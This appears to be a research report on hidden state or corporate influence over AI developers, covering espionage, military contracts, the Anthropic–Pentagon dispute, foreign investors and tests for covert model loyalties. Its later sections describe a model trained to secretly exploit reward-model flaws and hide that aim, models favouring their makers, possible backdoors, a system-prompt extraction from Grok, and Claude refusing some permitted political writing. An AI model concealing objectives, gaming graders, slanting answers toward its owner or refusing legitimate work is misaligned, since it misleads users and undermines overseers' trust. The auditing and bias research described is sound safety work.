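By late 2026, leading AI companies were hiring people with intelligence experience to counter espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published on November 24. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what the newspaper called "tented spaces". Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and the company's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

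Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It also has a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

Before its stock market listing, Anthropic said in a filing to US regulators that people had sought jobs there "under false identities" and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that foreign states and competitors might put pressure on employees after they joined. Identity checks at hiring can't detect pressure that begins later, which is one reason to keep monitoring staff who passed them.

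Hiring former intelligence officers probably makes it harder for a foreign service to place someone inside a company. But they mostly watch ordinary employees, and they report to the executives whose conduct is hardest to check. They may also stay friends with former colleagues in government, though that is not evidence of a hidden allegiance, and a company would be foolish to refuse their expertise. But the CIA ran Crypto AG through a few trusted people at the top, so a company worried about state influence should also guard against its own government's.

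### Suspicion by nationality

Ding and Li are Chinese names, and Alfozan is a Saudi one. A security manager might conclude from this that the company should watch its foreign staff more closely. The United States tried something similar with the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended in February 2022.

In 2021, MIT Technology Review built a database of 77 of the initiative's cases, involving 148 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others involved academics accused of failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions, not of stealing secrets. The conviction rate is low partly because some defendants live in China and may never face a US court.

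Some researchers were clearly prosecuted without good reason. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding Chinese ties from the Department of Energy. They dropped the case a year later, after department officials said he had not been required to disclose the ties. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. At his trial, an FBI agent had admitted using false information to put him on the federal no-fly list.

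When Matthew Olsen, the department's head of national security, ended the initiative, he said he had found no decision based on bias. But he accepted that the initiative had created a harmful perception that the department used a lower standard against people with ties to China. In a 2018 study of earlier prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, the legal scholar Andrew Kim found that about one in five defendants of Asian heritage was never proven guilty of a serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants.

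The fear spread well beyond the people who were charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent for a paper published in 2023. Of these, about 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving. The sample may overrepresent people with strong feelings, but if even half of that 61% left, it would be a serious loss to AI research. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions were from China, slightly more than were from the United States.

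Nationality is also a weak signal. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 5,000 employees have ties to some country, and two of them are spying for it. Treating all 1,000 as suspects means investigating 998 innocent people, while a spy from any other background gets less attention. Theodore Hall, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, was born in New York.

Foreign ties do sometimes matter. A government can threaten an employee's parents more easily if they live under its rule. Courts may also reasonably consider whether a defendant could flee to a country that has no extradition treaty with the United States, although Alfozan's lawyers objected that "nationality is not evidence of flight". But an employee whose family is under threat needs to be able to tell the company's security staff, and is less likely to do so if those staff already treat the employee as a suspect.

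Prosecutors were still able to charge Ding two years after the China Initiative ended. He was convicted on evidence of his conduct: the uploads, the undisclosed company and the talent-programme application. Google could have looked for the same behaviour in any employee, wherever they came from.

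## What contracts and public records show about military funding

Companies that take money from their own country's armed forces usually announce it in a press release, so names, dates and headline sums are mostly public. It is much harder to find out what the companies agreed to do.

### The four agreements of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. OpenAI's award had become public a month earlier, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it covered back-office work and frontline operations.

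The $200 million is a ceiling, and at signing the Pentagon committed only about a hundredth of it. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the procurement record for OpenAI's agreement, gives the initial commitment as $1,999,998 and the agreement's maximum value as about $2 million. EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) gives the same initial commitment for Google. By the end of March 2026, the total committed to OpenAI had risen by one dollar, although the Pentagon may account for classified work elsewhere. Adding up database entries would therefore produce a total about a hundredth of the one based on press releases.

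These are "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most procurement rules. Congress created them to attract companies that avoid government work because of those rules. The journalist Jack Poulson calls the transparency of such agreements "crumbling", and has written about a smaller one between OpenAI and US Cyber Command. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows that Cyber Command committed $3.5 million in October 2025, more than the recorded payments under the $200 million deal. It describes the work only as "AI platform training". Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, led Cyber Command until early 2024. Poulson asked OpenAI what it had done about a possible conflict of interest and got no answer. The record lists the award as competitive, and there is no public evidence that Nakasone had any part in it.

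HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, one of the July 2025 records, describes a $200 million frontier AI agreement with AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. OpenAI and Google have records under their own names, so AIQ Phase is presumably a legal vehicle for Anthropic or xAI, but the record lists no parent company.

### What a lawsuit added

The public learned little more about the terms until September 8, 2026, when the news site The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act with help from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents include the 2025 agreements and later amendments, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

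The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Their uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decisions and "warfighting". These prototypes later became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

All four agreements contain a clause that provides for the company and the Pentagon to share data with each other, which goes well beyond a sale of software. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the documents appeared to be the first to state explicitly how closely the two sides work together.

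The companies also had to forecast risks. AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, an excerpt from the same article, quotes the contracts' aim of helping the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" from upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the dangers of their own products, and would prefer independent assessments. Her objection is sound, but the Pentagon would be foolish not to ask the developer, which knows more than anyone else about its next model. It could then have someone else check the answer.

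Many of the pages are heavily redacted. They include one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that even basic facts about the Pentagon's AI systems are often hidden from members of Congress as well.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

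Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. The Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology that would refuse as rarely as possible. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in amendment P00003, which expanded the 2025 agreement.

Whether OpenAI accepted the phrase is disputed. A separate document signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, the Pentagon removed it, and The Intercept received an early draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the text was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted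 OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

OpenAI has confirmed that the Pentagon asked for such a model. *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article by 凤凰网, includes a later statement by Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss that the phrase is not in any current contract with OpenAI. It could still have been in an earlier contract, and an unredacted copy of the signed amendment would settle that question.

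The request may have had an ordinary reason. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs. Soldiers likewise have good reasons to ask about explosives. But a model that almost never refuses comes close to the open obedience that Forethought warns about. Trained refusals also work on a classified network, where the developer can't see what users ask.

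### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them a special version, Claude Gov, with looser rules that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Customers still could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. The Pentagon knew about both limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it signed the 2025 agreement.

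In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for military staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

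Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security by labeling it a supply chain risk, or treat it as essential by using the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits.

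Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal notice reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

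### Who should decide what the military does with a model

The government's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters choose a president and a Congress, Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, and the courts enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier can forbid what the law permits, it makes military policy without answering to voters. A military with a dozen AI suppliers might also have to follow a dozen different sets of company rules during a war.

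A vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses" also creates practical uncertainty, according to Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration. Michael told the court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If he is right, a commander might have had to wait for the company's answer during an attack.

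Anthropic replies that it never tried to run military operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. He justified the limit on autonomous weapons by what Anthropic knew about Claude's failures, which made the model too unreliable to kill without human control. A manufacturer can warn against using its product beyond its capacity without claiming a veto over defence policy.

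Amodei argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways that existing law did not anticipate. The government can lawfully hold much personal information, and people have been fairly safe because officials had no time to piece it together. AI removes that protection, but the law has not changed, so "all lawful uses" now permits more than lawmakers had in mind. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

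Both arguments are strong, and they are largely compatible, because the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and a company may decline to sell. A company's own limits are a poor substitute for law, since a new chief executive could drop them overnight. Congress could legislate on autonomous weapons and bulk surveillance, but until it does, the limits will depend on whether the Pentagon or the company needs the other more.

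### The accusation of possible sabotage

Michael justified the supply chain label in a four-page memo. Besides making the argument about who decides, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". With these warnings, a government applied the concern about tampering and secret loyalties to its own supplier.

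The court record gives little support to the claim about interference during operations. After Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. To provide an update, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it. The two usage limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

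A developer could still plant something in a model before delivery, and tests might miss it, as they mostly missed the narrow loyalties that researchers built into small models. But that risk applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, because officials kept negotiating and later discussed using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for sensitive work. This is good but not conclusive evidence about motives, because an agency might accept some risk to get a model that nobody else can offer.

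### Two courts reach different answers

The government had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One law, from 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. Lin temporarily blocked the label imposed under this law on March 26. On August 27 she ruled that the label was unlawful, that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her conclusion that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

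The other law, from 2018, refers to sabotage by "any person", which is easier to apply to an American company. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under this law, declined on April 8 to suspend the label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company might be enough to justify the label.

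On September 25, D.C. Circuit judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the supply chain risk label on Claude, and Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude. The industry group CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

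For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it has no legal backing for the wider boycott. Even before Lin's final ruling, government lawyers had accepted that contractors could use Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### The suppliers that replaced Anthropic

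OpenAI announced its own deal for the Pentagon's classified network within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the company's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Those principles sound very close to what the Pentagon had just rejected. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, because that depends on contract language that is only partly public.

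By May 1 the Pentagon had signed contracts for classified work with OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. In September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), which also quotes him as saying that it had been a mistake to rely on any single model.

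Michael was thinking of performance, since the leading company changes so often. Having several suppliers would also let the military cross-check models against each other, as Davidson suggested. It weakens the companies' bargaining position too, because with seven suppliers the Pentagon can more easily drop one that objects to something.

### How much influence the money could buy

If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million on each company over two years, each would get $100 million a year. The table compares that with annual revenue around the time of the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic stated their own figures. Google's figure is for its parent company, Alphabet, and xAI's is four times the revenue Bloomberg reported for the third quarter of 2025.

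| Company | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | More than $400 billion | Less than 0.03% |
| OpenAI | More than $20 billion | Less than 0.5% |
| Anthropic | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| xAI | About $430 million | 23% |

Three of the four companies could lose their contracts without much trouble, and Anthropic in effect chose to. The full contract amount would have been significant income only for xAI, and the Pentagon initially committed far less than that. In February 2026 xAI merged with SpaceX, which earns billions of dollars from government launches and satellites, so the government's influence over xAI has little to do with payments for AI.

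The threat of exclusion put far more money at risk than the contract was worth. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, because so many of its customers also sell to the military. The government could put heavy pressure on a company this way without paying it anything, so anyone who looked for hidden influence only in payments would miss it. This case became public because Anthropic refused and went to court, and there would be almost no record if a company had quietly given in.

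### Foreign governments as shareholders

Foreign state investment funds have openly put much more money into American AI developers than the Pentagon has. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Qatar's sovereign fund holds stakes in Anthropic and xAI. Singapore's GIC co-led the round in which Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. That month, Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, announced that it had put $3 billion into xAI, 15 times the maximum value of xAI's Pentagon agreement.

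Anthropic's policy on Gulf investment has changed. CNBC reported that in 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, on national security grounds, for the stake in the company that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling. In July 2025 Wired published a message from Amodei telling staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it", but thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without the money.

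An investor gains leverage over an AI company when the company needs its next few billion dollars and has only a few possible sources. A small stake doesn't let an investor give orders to engineers, and nobody has shown that a sovereign fund has influenced how a model behaves. The public usually learns who invested, but not whether the investor also got private briefings, early access to models or a promise to build data centres in its country.

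### What Chinese procurement records show

China's armed forces publish many of their tenders and contract awards. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won many of the contracts, but so did newer private firms. The notices leave out whatever the military considers too sensitive to publish.

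Among large language models, DeepSeek's come up most often in Chinese military tenders. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen such tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A US official had earlier told Reuters that the procurement records of the Chinese military and affiliated organisations mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. The official also said that DeepSeek willingly supported the military, a claim Reuters could not verify.

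These records are evidence of military use, but not of military funding. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military contractor can download a model, adapt it and sell the result to the army without paying or telling DeepSeek. The same is true of American models with public weights. In 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama. C4ISRNet, a defence news site, reported in July 2026 that Chinese researchers had also used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. An army can therefore use a developer's models without a contract, even if the developer would refuse to supply it.

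### No documented case of covert funding

All these arrangements have undisclosed terms, but the company knows who is paying. There is no publicly documented case of covert funding at a frontier developer.

The CIA's venture fund, In-Q-Tel, invests openly, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that it had not announced more than 100 of its roughly 325 investments. The companies knew where the money came from. An American agency has little need to deceive an American developer, because it can offer a classified contract that legally binds the staff to secrecy. Covert funding is more useful to a foreign state, or to an agency that wants work its own government would not approve.

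Secret government funding of research has happened in other fields. In the 1950s and 1960s the CIA paid for psychological research through a foundation, the Human Ecology Fund, and some of the academics who took its grants did not know the money came from the agency. The CIA destroyed most of its files on the larger programme, MKUltra, in 1973. Much of what the public knows comes from financial records that survived and turned up in 1977 after a Freedom of Information Act request.

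The lack of a known case at an AI company is weak evidence that none exists, partly because the companies are so young. Full proof of who owned Crypto AG emerged 50 years after the secret purchase. On that timetable, a covert stake in OpenAI from its founding in 2015 would come to light in 2065. People also trade shares in private AI companies through chains of investment vehicles, and the company may not know who ultimately owns them. A stock market listing helps a little, because US law makes investors identify themselves once they hold more than 5% of a listed company's shares, though smaller holders can usually stay anonymous.

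The absence of evidence of secret funding is more reassuring about large sums than about small ones. A frontier developer needs billions of dollars, and its auditors and other investors would want to know where a billion came from. But a hidden funder might be able to influence a model by paying a few hundred thousand dollars to a researcher who works on post-training, and that payment would never appear in the company's accounts.

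## Tests of whether a model serves an undisclosed interest

If a hidden funder influenced a model, the effect should appear in the model's behaviour. Anyone can question a released model, and several groups have systematically looked for signs that one favours a government, a party or its own maker. Other researchers have planted a hidden aim in a test model and asked auditors to find it, which lets them check the auditors' findings against a known answer.

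### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Within days users noticed that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views before giving an opinion, which surprised some experts, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). The data scientist Jeremy Howard documented it first. When he asked about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer concerned Musk's views, as MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports. The news site TechCrunch then got similar results on other controversial topics.

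The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt, when he asked Grok to say in one word whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). The displayed summary of Grok's reasoning showed that it searched for Musk's stance and then for his posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It answered "Israel". In another user's test, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it gave a long comparison of both sides.

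Willison got Grok to print its system prompt, since an instruction there would have been the simplest explanation for the behavior. The printed prompt didn't mention Musk, and the only relevant instruction was to look for sources that represented all parties. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner.

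xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said that it did not want this behaviour and was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

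Users caught this behaviour easily because they could see the searches. If Grok had learned Musk's opinions during training, it could have given the same one-word answer without searching for them.

An experiment in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives xAI's explanation some independent support. Researchers told several models that they were "Kingo", a model that doesn't exist. The models then strongly preferred Ramp AI, the fictitious company that had supposedly trained Kingo. They could not have learned this preference in training, so telling a model who made it can be enough to produce favouritism. This makes an accident at xAI quite believable, though it can't rule out a deliberate choice.

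### Whether other models favour their makers

Models commonly show mild favouritism towards their makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how models treat stories of controversy about their own maker and about other AI companies. A score of zero means equal treatment, and a positive score means the model goes easier on its maker. Grok 4.20 scored 0.183, the highest of the models listed, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.133. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.037 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.031, both small but statistically distinguishable from zero. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.017, with a margin of error that included zero.

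Other tests give mixed results. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a test in which models estimated how likely language models are to lead to human-level AI by 2035, with a different AI company tagged in the question each time. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the tag was Anthropic. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer whether or not the tag was OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the tag was Google. Google is very unlikely to have deliberately trained its model to give lower estimates when Google is tagged. If that shift was accidental, a shift of similar size in a company's favor could presumably be accidental too.

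Grok 4.20's score is harder to dismiss because it is about six times GPT-5.5's and came more than a year after xAI promised a fix. But the Kingo result applies here too, and a company can end up with a flattering model because nobody there prioritized removing the flattery.

### State narratives in Chinese models

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested three DeepSeek models against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The absolute rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12%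 of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the slant was in the weights rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

CAISI has an interest in the results of its tests. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced them as proof that "American AI dominates", and the centre has instructions to look for malign influence in foreign models. The finding is still credible, partly because academics have found much the same.

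Two months later CAISI used a larger set of questions on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For each question, CAISI had a list of party talking points and measured the share that the model's answer agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives an average of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. Someone testing only in English could therefore have concluded that the model was nearly free of censorship.

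On some subjects the pattern is reversed. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Chinese models did worse in English on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek Chat scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese and 1 out of 10 in English. Of the 17 models tested, 15 changed their political stance with the language of the question, so a test in one language can miss stances that appear in another.

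Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tried to distinguish deliberate restriction from other explanations for how models answer. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

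Training data could explain some of this, because censors have already removed a lot from the Chinese internet. If it explained all of it, refusals should depend mainly on the language of the question, but Pan and Xu found that switching language made much less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so they weren't simply unhelpful. ChatGLM refused the least of the four Chinese models, possibly because it came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, or because of its academic origins.

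Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish a cause. The best evidence of intention is China's rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and many of them to pass a security assessment before release. The rules are public, so this is not a secret loyalty in the strict sense, even if someone abroad who downloads DeepSeek has never heard of them.

### Slants that no developer chose

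American models show some of the same slant, though no law requires it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found 3.1 million Chinese documents in a public collection of training text that matched material from state-coordinated media. That was 1.64% of the Chinese text, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. They then further trained one of Meta's older open models on 6,400 state-media documents. Its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

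Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain the commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in Chinese and in English. Nine human raters, who did not know which answer was which, found the Chinese version more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, notes that none of this shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American developers. A government that controls its press can bias a foreign model without bribing or recruiting anyone, and might not know it has done so.

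Osmonbekov also describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board that shows how easily someone could mistake such a slant for a favour. The board's researchers asked ten commercial models to write political criticism, including protest flyers. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against President Trump, but refused all five against the Saudi crown prince and all five against Thailand's king. Someone could attribute the Saudi refusals to investor influence because Gulf state funds hold stakes in Anthropic, but Thailand's king is not known to have made any such investment. Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly always mentioned local laws in its reasoning when it refused similar requests about Thailand and Cambodia, and Claude may well have been overcautious about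 such laws too.

### Whether models reflect their creators' ideology

In the broadest comparison, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people. They chose this over direct political questions because models' answers to those change with small changes in wording. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the text portrayed the person. They ran the tests in late 2024 in the six official languages of the United Nations, wherever a model supported them.

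The results mostly split by the country where the models were developed. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

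Despite their paper's title, Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify the causes, since most developers reveal too little about how they build their models. Language and origin are also hard to separate, because a Russian model that supports only Russian and English was probably trained on a larger share of Russian text than an American model. The researchers also reject the idea of a neutral position against which to measure bias, and warn that governments could abuse laws that demand neutrality.

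Newer models can be much more partisan when forced to choose. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in almost 500 races in the US midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate and not hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the version for software developers, and that ChatGPT declined to answer. Parikh said he later used simple tricks to get largely the same recommendations from the consumer apps.

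Musk has given large sums to Republicans, but Grok's choices do not by themselves show that it serves its owner. GPT's slant was even stronger, and few people would conclude that OpenAI secretly works for the Democratic Party. Grok's choices also depended heavily on what it found online. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also noticed additional hidden instructions in some of the requests to Grok. If they are right, a printed system prompt like the one Willison obtained may not include every instruction the company gives the model.

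### Why a slant does not reveal an intention

A test that records only a model's answers can't show why an answer is biased. The same biased answer could come from state media in the training data, a cautious reading of foreign law, a line in the prompt about who made the model, or a chief executive's secret order.

A slant is weaker evidence of secret training the more often it appears in models without such training. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that a company has secretly trained its model to favour its founder. Suppose also that a test would find favouritism in every model trained this way, but also in 60% of models that were not. If the test finds favouritism in the company's model, the investigator's estimate should rise only from 1% to about 1.7%.

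A clean result is also weak evidence that a model serves no undisclosed interest. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying kind of subversion because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. A competent plotter would avoid it for the same reason. A model with a hidden loyalty activated only by a signal could answer thousands of survey questions exactly as a model without that loyalty would.

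### Anthropic's auditing game

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown intentions by planting a hidden aim themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a model that secretly sought high scores from a reward model, an automatic grader that companies often use to score answers during training. The researchers made up a list of flaws that such graders supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The test model exploited these flaws even when users would not have wanted it to. It also exploited flaws that it had read about but never practised, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim and not just a set of habits.

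Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send it messages and read the replies, as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

The successful teams used several kinds of evidence. They studied the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activity into many components, some of which match recognisable ideas. They also provoked the model into odd behaviour, for example by having it write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to keep quiet had less effect. And they searched the training data, which contained documents about the grader's supposed flaws that were nearly direct evidence of the hidden objective.

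Access probably made the difference, but a single game with four teams can't establish this. Even if access didn't matter, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with the least access. The three successful teams all had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two a regulator should demand.

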